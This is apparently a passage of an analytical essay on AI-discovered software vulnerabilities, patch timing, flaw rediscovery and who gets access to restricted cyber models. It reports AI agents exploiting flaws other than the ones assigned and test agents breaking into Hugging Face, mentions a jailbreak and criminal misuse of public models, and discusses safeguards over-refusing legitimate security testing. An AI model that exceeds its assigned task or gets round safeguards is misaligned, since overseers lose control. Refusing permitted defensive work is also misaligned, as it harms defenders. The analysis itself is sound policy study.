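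OpenAI, Wiz and Chainguard also found the flaws, so it would have been risky to rely on attackers never finding them. One could still object that the search created the danger. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody would have exploited the flaws without AI, and criminals with downloaded models might have taken much longer to find them than these expert teams, at least two of which had frontier models.

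The head start did little to help people install the fix. The maintainers used almost all of the 71 days to write and test it, and ordinary administrators had only 18 and a half hours' notice before its release. This is hard to avoid for software that other people run, because giving everyone the fix also gives it to attackers. But a company can secretly update a service it runs itself, as GitLab did with its main website before disclosing the later of its October flaws.

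The PHP project released official fixes for versions 8.2 and above, but a large share of websites run older ones. In one analysis of 7.2 million PHP sites, 46% of those that revealed their version were on an unsupported one. Tom's Hardware puts the unsupported share of installations at 73%. Sundararajan notes that volunteers, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, prepared fixes for some older versions. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, went offline briefly and used Claude to write fixes for its own old versions. A small shop with an old website and no technical staff could do neither, so it gained nothing from the head start, while attackers learned from the disclosure where to look.

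On 19 November, PHP fixed another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, when many administrators still hadn't installed the October update. These flaws affect only unusual setups, so they are less urgent, but the fixes give attackers another set of changes to study.

### Shortening the patch gap

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Mozilla's smaller updates used to come monthly, so this removes a good part of the wait between a public fix and its release. Attackers still have several days, and Epoch AI's exploits took less than two. Weekly releases also do little for equipment that owners can update only during a yearly shutdown.

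Ament and colleagues also recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Attackers could read Firefox fixes a median of 19 days before users could install them, and keeping the fixes private could remove most of that gap. But fewer outsiders could then check a fix before release. Once the update is out, attackers can still compare the old program with the new one, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. And if many companies need the private fix in advance, as with PHP, one of them may release it early.

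Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic before it reaches a website, began blocking known forms of the PHP attack about nine hours before the official disclosure. The protection included customers on its free plan and required no work from them, so it helped even websites whose owners hadn't heard of the flaws.

Fastly, a Cloudflare competitor, objects to such early blocking in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, though it doesn't name Cloudflare. Anyone can send requests to a protected website, see which ones the network blocks and work out what the flaw is. Attackers can then use the flaw against websites the filter doesn't cover, or look for a version of the attack that gets through. Cloudflare did see thousands of attempts before the disclosure, but the news and Calif's video had already leaked by then, so the filter may not have prompted any of them.

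OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the process of fixing PHP too slow and manual for the number of flaws he expects in the coming months. He suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair other people's servers, Mother Jones reports. Such repairs could reach websites that have no filter in front of them and whose owners don't install fixes. But a repair can break a website, and a government that changed millions of servers without their owners' help could not easily test each one first.

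## Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Publishing a fix that exposes users who are slow to update is still worthwhile if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Researchers use the term "rediscovery" for independently finding a vulnerability that someone else already knows about. The case for giving defenders a head start depends on rediscovery, because if attackers would never have found the flaws that Glasswing's partners closed, closing them prevented no attacks.

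### A pool of 100 flaws and a pool of 10,000

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders fix 80 of them during a head start. Attackers then get a comparable model and find 10 of the original 100 at random. On average, defenders will already have fixed 8 of those 10, so attackers can't use them.

If the program has 10,000 flaws, the same 80 repairs cover only 0.8% of them. On average, defenders would have fixed 0.08 of the 10 flaws that attackers find, and attackers would have to find about 125 flaws to reach one that defenders had fixed.

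If flaws are few and attackers and defenders find the same ones, each repair leaves an attacker without one to exploit. Repair changes little if flaws are practically endless, because an attacker who loses one finds another.

Even with the small pool, defenders aren't safe, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If attackers have found 10 of the 100 flaws and defenders have fixed 80, the chance that all 10 have been fixed is just under 10%. If defenders have fixed 95, the chance is about 58%. The last few repairs therefore do the most to raise the chance of shutting attackers out completely.

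In reality, neither side searches at random. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and a weaker model mostly finds the easy ones. Suppose the attackers' model can find only 200 of the 10,000 flaws. If defenders concentrate their 80 repairs on those 200, they close 40% of what attackers can find, instead of the 0.8% they would expect to close by repairing flaws at random. The size of the pool therefore matters much less if defenders can tell which flaws attackers will reach first. One way to tell is to run the models that attackers already have, and start by repairing the flaws those models find.

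Overlap can also be lower than chance would suggest. If defenders search popular open-source libraries while attackers search old firewalls, they may rarely find the same flaw, even when there are few to find.

### An old argument about whether repair helps

Researchers were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla compared the damage from publishing a flaw with the damage from not publishing it. Once someone publishes a flaw and its fix, attackers use it against people who haven't updated, which does damage C_pub. If nobody publishes it, there is no damage unless attackers find it themselves, with probability p. In that case, they use it secretly, doing damage C_priv, until defenders notice and publish a fix. C_pub then follows too.

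Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, or equivalently p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub). If secret attacks do nine times as much damage as attacks after the fix, as might be true of a browser that updates itself, p only has to exceed 10%. For software that people rarely update, the ratio could be reversed, and p would have to exceed 90%.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. He counted how many flaws people found in each of four operating-system releases from 1996 to 2000 as it aged. None showed a clear decline. When he pooled 1,391 flaws and made several assumptions that favoured repair, he estimated that the supply had a half-life of about 2.5 years. But he couldn't rule out that the supply wasn't shrinking at all, in which case p would be close to zero for most flaws. He thought it most likely that people rediscover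 a few obvious flaws but not the large remainder.

The programmer Ben Laurie objected that fixing a hole must still help, because attackers then have to find another one before they can break in. Rescorla replied that nobody is breaking in through a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher knows about. Another critic, Thor Lancelot Simon, said that in his experience people in the same field find the same bugs because they think alike. Rescorla accepted that this was an open question and hadn't been studied enough.

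Ozment took up that question in 2005 in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credit the people who report flaws, and checked whether those credited for the same flaw had worked together. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who reported the flaw while Microsoft was preparing the fix, which usually took less than three months.

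Two studies from 2017 reached quite different figures. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied records of bugs in popular software such as Chrome and Android. Schneier summarized their results in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017).

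| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Someone else reports the flaw to Microsoft before the fix is out | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The flaw behind a secret exploit becomes publicly known | About 5.7% a year |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Someone else reports the flaw within a year | 15 to 20% |

Part of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers could see. People who collect exploits want flaws that will stay secret and have no reason to keep publicly known ones, so their collections favour flaws that are hard to find. Public bug hunters concentrate on a few famous programs, often with the same tools, so they find the same flaws more often. None of the three studies could count attackers who kept the flaws they found secret.

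Only the highest of these rates exceeds the 10% needed in the self-updating browser example, and none is close to the 90% needed for software that people rarely update. However, the rates cover a year at most, and an attacker has longer than that to find a flaw that nobody fixes.

### Old code gets safer until the tools improve

Better data also weakened Rescorla's claim that flaws don't run out. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD to the code changes that introduced them. Of these, 87 predated the start of the study in 1998. People reported fewer of these old flaws over time, and the decline was statistically strong but slow. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

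Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both had become more secure with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in one month. So both programs had been running out of flaws that people could find with the tools they had, but many others remained. Ozment warned in 2005 that a new technique for finding flaws can cause a sudden spike in discoveries.

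The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them, which neither OpenBSD study could measure. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software the number of people fixing vulnerabilities changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few reported flaws may therefore mean only that fewer people were working on security.

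The PHP flaws of October show that assuming a steady rate of discovery can be badly misleading. By thezvi's account, the bug was 14 years old when four teams found it within about ten weeks. Not all of them worked independently, but Wiz appears to have found the flaws on its own, and two independent discoveries in about ten weeks is a lot after 14 years.

This fits Ozment's explanations for rediscovery. He expected people to find the same flaws when they used similar tools, when the critical part of a program was small, or when a new kind of flaw led people to look for more examples. Frontier models are similar tools, and many people now use them. For a flaw that such a model can find, p is probably far higher than it was in 2017, which makes early repair more valuable.

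### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

Shared tools produce many collisions only if there aren't too many flaws for them to find. The best evidence comes from the Linux kernel. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the kernel's latest version to look for privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the results.

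One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these in isolated test machines, then built 1,169 working exploits for the most promising ones. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw and counted 948 distinct flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw.

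In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these took control of the machine through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. That would be surprising if such flaws were rare, although several agents may have found the same easy one.

While OpenAI was working, Linux's maintainers were fixing bugs of the same kind. By the end of OpenAI's ten days of scanning and analysis, they had patched 61 privilege-escalation bugs and had fixes for another 43 on the way, while 299 more were under public discussion. News reports disagree about whether these bugs were among those OpenAI found. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* counts the 61 among OpenAI's 948 and concludes that not all of OpenAI's finds were new. Hackaday writes that other contributors patched more than 100 bugs besides OpenAI's.

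The disagreement matters because the overlap helps estimate how many bugs there are to find. If OpenAI's list contained half of the bugs that other people found independently, it would probably contain about half of all the bugs that current methods can find, for a total near 1,900. If it contained only a tenth, the total would be nearer 9,500. Both estimates would be too low if everyone had been searching the same popular parts of the kernel.

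If TechRadar's reading is right, at least 104 of the 948 bugs (11%) already had a fix or were about to get one, and up to 43% were known in some form. Many of the bugs would then be rediscoveries, although some may have been public only because OpenAI had just reported them. If Hackaday's reading is right, two groups searched the same code in the same ten days, and each found many bugs that the other missed.

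Either way, the kernel looks much more like the pool of 10,000 than the pool of 100. An attacker who already has an account on a machine needs only one of these flaws, and hundreds were open at once. OpenAI advised treating an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as equivalent to full control when the attacker is well resourced. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Many of these are minor, because the kernel's developers assign catalogue numbers very freely, but a nearly fourfold rise does not suggest that the supply is running down.

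OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's hardened kernel, which exposes less code to attackers. The system built 21 privilege-escalation exploits for $32,936. That was fewer than on the ordinary kernel, but OpenAI also spent far less, and each exploit cost only about a fifth more, so the flaws may not have been much harder to find.

### Why the lead has to be won again

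The October result was a large advance on what OpenAI's models had done months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) listed OpenAI's Linux results in June, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the July results.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Privilege-escalation exploits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June | 24 | Not known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 166 | $513,690 |
| Unreleased cybersecurity model | October | 948 | $1,213,430 |

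OpenAI spent more than twice as much in October as in July, so the model alone doesn't explain the increase in flaws found. But the cost per exploit also fell, from about $3,100 to $1,280. Most of the 948 flaws were probably already in the kernel in July. Maintainers who had fixed all 166 by August could reasonably, but wrongly, have thought they were nearly finished.

Anthropic's models made a similar advance on flaws that attackers can reach over a network. In April, Mythos Preview found some in the kernel but couldn't exploit them. In October, according to Hackaday, an Anthropic researcher reported a kernel flaw that a Claude model had exploited to take full control of certain Linux servers remotely. One security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw people scanning the internet for them. The kernel's maintainers fixed the flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu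 and Red Hat, two of the most widely used distributions, were still vulnerable on 31 October.

Each stronger model lets people find more flaws, including old ones that earlier models missed. Repairs made with the previous model still help, because attackers usually have a model closer to that one. But defenders have to start over on the newly findable flaws, and their lead lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

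Defenders can easily fall behind under these conditions. As an invented example, suppose a new model appears every five months and makes 1,000 more flaws findable, attackers catch up with each model after five months, and maintainers can close 600 flaws in that time. When attackers catch up with the first model, 400 flaws are still open. When they catch up with the second, 800 are open, then 1,200. Attackers have more open flaws to exploit after each round, even though defenders get a head start every time. Restricting each model for longer would help, and so would a faster way to write fixes, but defenders control only the second.

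### When more searching starts to favour defenders

If models eventually find nearly every flaw, this race could end in the defenders' favour. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. They gave the search for software flaws as an example.

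Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share s of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders haven't fixed. If defenders fix everything they find, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × s × (1 − s). If they fix only half of what they find, it is 100 × s × (1 − s/2).

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
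|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 |
| 95% | about 5 | about 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of a program's flaws, better tools mostly help attackers, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. Once each side finds more than half, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers discover, and better tools help defenders. The difference between a small pool of flaws and a large one is therefore partly a difference in the share each side can find. Even a kernel with 10,000 flaws would eventually become safe if defenders could find and fix them all.

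In the last column, though, where defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, attackers gain on them with every improvement in search tools. This is a serious problem for the optimistic view, because by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The final share should be higher. A developer therefore can't give defenders the advantage just by training a better model.

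Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long term. OpenAI similarly predicts that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project has, while weaker models may be able to build exploits once those flaws are public. That would put software near the bottom of the table, where the outcome depends entirely on how much defenders fix. A head start is most useful before then, when attackers would gain the most from having the same tools as defenders.

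### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws without finding each one. Many of the most dangerous flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. They are common in C, the programming language in which most of the Linux kernel and PHP are written. The PHP flaws were memory errors, according to Sundararajan, who works on formal verification. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such errors, so code written in them has far fewer serious flaws for even the best model to find.

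Switching to memory-safe languages takes years. Google started writing much of Android's new code in them around 2019. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities at that time to 24% by 2024. Google mostly left the old code alone, reasoning that flaws there become rarer as people find and fix them. That was sensible with the tools of the time, but old code is a bigger risk than it seemed now that models can find flaws from the 1990s.

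Rewriting the old code would be an enormous job. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, and Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of OpenBSD's code hadn't changed in seven and a half years. AI can speed up the translation, but someone has to check that the new program does everything the old one did, including anything undocumented.

Formal verification goes further. An expert describes in mathematical terms what a program must do, then proves that the code always does it. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Formal verification used to take too much work for most software, but on 22 October Anthropic said it had used AI to check over 100 open-source libraries this way and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed.

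Sundararajan points out that a proof can be correct and the program still unsafe if the description behind the proof leaves out something the program ought to guarantee. People who understand the software have to check that the mathematical description matches what they meant, and this is hard to automate. Verified libraries also usually run on an operating system that nobody has verified.

Isolation is quicker to set up. OpenAI recommends running programs inside sandboxes, which limit what an attacker can reach after breaking into a program. This helps regardless of which flaw the attacker used, so it keeps some of its value even when a new model finds many more flaws. But sandboxes are software too, and attackers may find a way out.

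Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, wrote in October that things would get a lot worse before they got better and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. Even if he is right, 18 months is almost four times as long as the lead from Mythos Preview lasted.

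## Who is left out, and what restriction costs

If defenders have to regain their lead with every new model, those without early access miss out each time. Glasswing's roughly two hundred members were a tiny share of those who, by Anthropic's own estimate, would need such tools. The restriction can still be worthwhile if those members protect most of the others, or if the others lose little by waiting.

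### Why developers keep the list short

Every organisation on the list gives thieves another chance to steal a login. Suppose each has a 0.2% chance, an invented figure, of losing control of its access during the head start. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. With 200 it is 33%, and with 2,000 it is 98%.

Anthropic could close a stolen account once it noticed the theft, but a thief may not need long. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit from a public fix in just under an hour.

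Each new member also tends to add less benefit than the last. Mozilla's fixes reached Firefox users who had never heard of Mythos Preview. A developer that starts with the makers of the most widely used software can therefore protect many people through a few dozen organisations. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this number comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. It also counts flaws found, not fixed. Still, if partners fixed even a tenth of them, many outsiders probably now run safer software.

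But the partners fix only their own code, so Mozilla and Microsoft won't repair a clinic's badly built booking site. Access to Mythos might not have helped the clinic much, since public models did at least as well as Mythos in Semgrep's rough test on a common kind of website flaw.

Clinics mainly lack security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations" that chronically underinvest in security and compete with banks for the few available specialists. These organizations have managed partly because there weren't enough skilled attackers to target them, and cheap AI could change that. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), advised companies to spend about five minutes on the expansion news and then return to their own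 patching.

The organisations that most need help are also the hardest to admit. New Glasswing members must meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is sensible because a badly defended hospital is more likely to have its login stolen. Researchers who apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme, need a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which newcomers don't have.

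Exclusion from the model itself probably most hurts people who could use it well but aren't on the list, such as independent researchers, maintainers of well-tested open-source projects and software companies outside the United States. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a test, while the public model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. So a skilled defender with public models can find most of what Mythos finds if the safeguards don't block the work, though the missing sixth may include some of the worst flaws.

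### Countries that asked and waited

In April, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and it hadn't been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview.

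Several large American banks also got the model before European ones. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and avoid misuse, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Giving every institution access would have required Anthropic to secure thousands of logins. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that European banks might get access within days or weeks.

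Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is a good objection by Anthropic's own reasoning, because if restriction protects outsiders through the companies that maintain their software, leaving out an Indian maintainer also leaves its American customers exposed. The June expansion included Indian organisations, but Anthropic didn't name them. Data Ingenious, an Indian email provider, didn't announce its access to Mythos 5.2 until 21 November.

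Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in late May, and news reports named the agency among Glasswing's recipients in June, but ENISA waited months while the two sides negotiated what it could use and how. The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA had Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). When that report appeared on 10 September, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two weeks.

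ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK institute didn't either, according to one unnamed source, although it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before the November release.

These delays may have prevented few repairs, because government agencies mostly advise others instead of maintaining widely used software. The delays did deprive agencies of information, because an agency that can't test a model has to rely on the developer or another government to tell it how urgently its country's hospitals should prepare. Mosk's comparison suggests that exclusion did affect repairs at software companies, since disclosures rose much faster at Glasswing firms than at those that couldn't join.

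### Depending on Washington

Foreign defenders can also lose access they already have. After the export-control directive of 12 June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for everyone. By 28 June it had the US government's approval to restore some access, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). Business Standard reports that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved even after the government eased the restrictions.

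The dependence continues under Anthropic's new programme. The US government helps vet the top tier, so a European grid operator that wants the fewest restrictions has to satisfy a foreign government as well as an American company.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that restriction gives a few companies and US agencies too much control over who can use AI and what answers they get. It warns that a government could use reviews and export controls to punish a company it dislikes. The US government became interested in such measures soon after a public clash over the military use of Anthropic's models. But the commentary also reports that Amazon alerted White House officials to a jailbreak in Fable on the day of the directive, so the government had a security reason too. Outsiders can't tell which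 reason mattered more, and a foreign company deciding whether to rely on Mythos has to allow for both. The commentary predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models instead.

It also argues that restricting access takes money and attention away from patching and other defences. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027. Such a cut could easily do more harm than a few months' access to Mythos does good. But the commentary doesn't show that restriction caused the proposal, and the same government could both fund CISA and restrict models. Anthropic's programme also brought at least some new money for open-source security.

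The Stimson commentary concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but it rejects restriction as a permanent policy because open-weight models would soon catch up. It expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year, and GLM-5.3 arrived two months later.

### Security work that public models refuse

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, argues against restriction because defenders need the models' abilities to judge how serious a flaw is and to respond to a break-in. A small public office, unlike a large company, can't make up for a missing tool by hiring people. Baloo accepts that capable models let more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and that restricting them can slow that spread even if it doesn't stop the best attackers. But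 she compares the policy to American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which she says "primarily delayed defenders".

In terms of the simple exposure model, Baloo is claiming that restriction delays defenders more than it delays attackers. AISLE has a commercial interest in wide access. She also says attackers rarely worry about budgets, which doesn't fit the criminals who ran ARTEX mostly on very cheap models. But her claim about delays is plausible wherever attackers can already do what they want with a downloaded model. Restriction then gives defenders no lead to offset any legitimate work it blocks.

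Refusals block legitimate work. The nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability, but the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

Anthropic's own test of its verification tiers also shows how restrictions can hinder legitimate security work. It gave Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. For an unverified user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. The safeguards worked as designed, but they treat a security worker who wants to test their own company's network by attacking it the same as a criminal until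 the company has Red Team Access. Approval takes a few weeks, and independent testers can't apply.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. A company under attack can start using an open-weight model immediately, while even a two-day wait for verification could be far too long. The article doesn't explain why Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, though. The reason could have been refusals, cost, privacy or familiarity, so the case doesn't prove that closed models had refused to help.

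Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Papadatos's point fits the evidence on patching better. Unlike Hugging Face, most hospitals don't have engineers who can put a downloaded model to work in an emergency.

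Z.ai takes a different approach from Anthropic to helping small teams. CNA reports that, besides publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai announced an "Open Source Shield" to audit open-source projects, give model access for defensive work and add code auditing to its programming product. Z.ai still planned to choose which projects to audit and to reserve the most sensitive functions of its own service for verified users. But because the weights are public, both attackers and teams that Z.ai turns down can run the model themselves if they have the hardware.

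Since late August, some of Anthropic's blocking has been harder to justify. Opus 4.8, which answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, scored well below GLM-5.3 at building exploits in the Japanese institute's test. A defender who asks Fable whether a bug is exploitable may therefore get weaker help than an attacker gets from a model on their own computer. Anthropic could replace the fallback with a stronger model whenever open-weight models improve. This would probably add little risk, as long as the fallback were no better at attacks than models anyone can download.

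### Whether restriction serves the developer

Critics suspect that Anthropic restricts its models partly for its own benefit. Willison and Stenberg both thought the alarm over Mythos was partly marketing. Anthropic also filed to go public the same week it expanded Glasswing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026).

The timing is weak evidence of a publicity motive, because a company preparing to sell shares would want good news at any time. Government tests are a better check. CAISI and the UK institute both measured a large advance in Mythos Preview over public models, which they should not have found if the danger had been mostly publicity. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but its main claim held up.

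A shortage of computing capacity could partly explain why the access list was short in April, but not why Anthropic has kept blocking the most dangerous cybersecurity work since June. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have been able to serve everyone in April. But in June it opened Fable 5 to the public with that work still blocked, and Fable 5 takes about as much computing to serve as Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model.

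It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wants to protect its market position. Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But a company can get some of Mythos's abilities without verification by becoming a Claude Enterprise customer and using Claude Security. This may be because a product that scans code gives its user less freedom than the model itself and so needs less vetting, but a company that only wanted more large customers would do the same.

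Anthropic's treatment of distillation looks worse. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users when a risky request had gone to a weaker model, unless the request looked like an attempt at distillation. Those users got the weaker answers without knowing it. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, the Stimson Center writes. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic from competitors, and it also has a safety purpose, because a copy can reproduce the model's abilities without its safeguards. That purpose did not justify hiding the switch from legitimate researchers.

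Anthropic's decisions on applications would be better evidence. It could publish how many it refuses and why, how long customers and non-customers wait, and whether applicants with competing products do worse than similar applicants without them. Outsiders can also watch whether Anthropic keeps blocking an ability after an open-weight model offers it. By then the safety reason for blocking it is mostly gone, so continued blocking would need another explanation.

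### Making restriction cheaper for those outside

On 21 August, a week before GLM-5.3's probable release, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. According to ThaiCERT, projects can apply for help fixing vulnerabilities and setting up repeatable security reviews.

The $35 million fund could pay to find over 27,000 more flaws at the $1,280 per flaw that OpenAI paid in its October search of Linux, but maintainers already can't keep up with the reports they have. The same money could pay about 230 engineers for a year, assuming $150,000 each. If the fund mainly pays for running the model, as Glasswing's usage credits did, it will lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws.

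A shared scanning service lets defenders benefit from a restricted model without a login to it. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, lets open-source maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A small project doesn't have to learn to run the model, and a thief who breaks into the project can't use the model to attack someone else. Stenberg's team still had to sort through Anthropic's reports on curl and confirmed few of them as vulnerabilities, so a service that also checked its findings and drafted usable fixes would help more. Hospitals can't use such a service for most of their software because they don't have the source code.

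Ee and Kraprayoon would therefore reach many organisations at once through the cloud companies and security providers that already serve them. For water, energy and other essential services, they want governments to fund suitable tools and send engineers to install them. They cite UPGRADE, a programme of more than $40 million at the US health research agency ARPA-H that is building tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. One team is making simulated hospitals to test the tools. A government could also promise to buy any tool that meets a set standard, which would give security companies a reason to build for customers they now neglect.

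Verification could be faster too. A three-week wait for Red Team Access would have taken up about 15% of the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Most of what a developer has to check about an applicant, such as who they are and what they have done before, doesn't depend on the model, so developers can check it before a launch. Anthropic's programme already covers future models, so an organisation it approved in October could have a head start from the first day of the next release, if Anthropic offers the new model to its whole tier at once.

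Faster decisions about access would still leave open who should make them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO that he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks, and he wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology. Letting the US government decide who is on the list would address his concern about companies but not the Stimson Center's concern about political leverage, and it would do little for India or the EU. A panel from several countries could set public criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for maintainers whom a developer has no commercial reason to notice. It would have to work much faster than the negotiations over ENISA, which took more than three months, when the whole head start lasted less than five.

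## How the trade-off is assessed

Any company, government or international panel that decides who gets a model needs a way to tell whether the restriction does more good than harm. Some methods examine the model before release, and others look at what attackers do afterwards. They can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Comparing a model with what attackers already have

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed it as the standard for judging open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, anyone who claims that a model is dangerous should first say what the threat is, how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. They should then show what the model adds and how easily defenders could cope with the added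 risk. The researchers found that the research available at the time wasn't good enough to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models in several areas, including cyberattacks.

By this standard, Mythos Preview was much more dangerous to browsers, which older models could rarely exploit, than to neglected websites. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares the situation to a public bike rack where some bikes have strong locks, some have weak ones and many have none, so better bolt cutters make no difference to the unlocked bikes.

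*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two services flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with an open-weight model on their own computer, and he calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an unwinnable battle. For this kind of hacking he is probably right, and the marginal risk of Mythos Preview was close to zero. But the case provides little evidence about better-defended targets.

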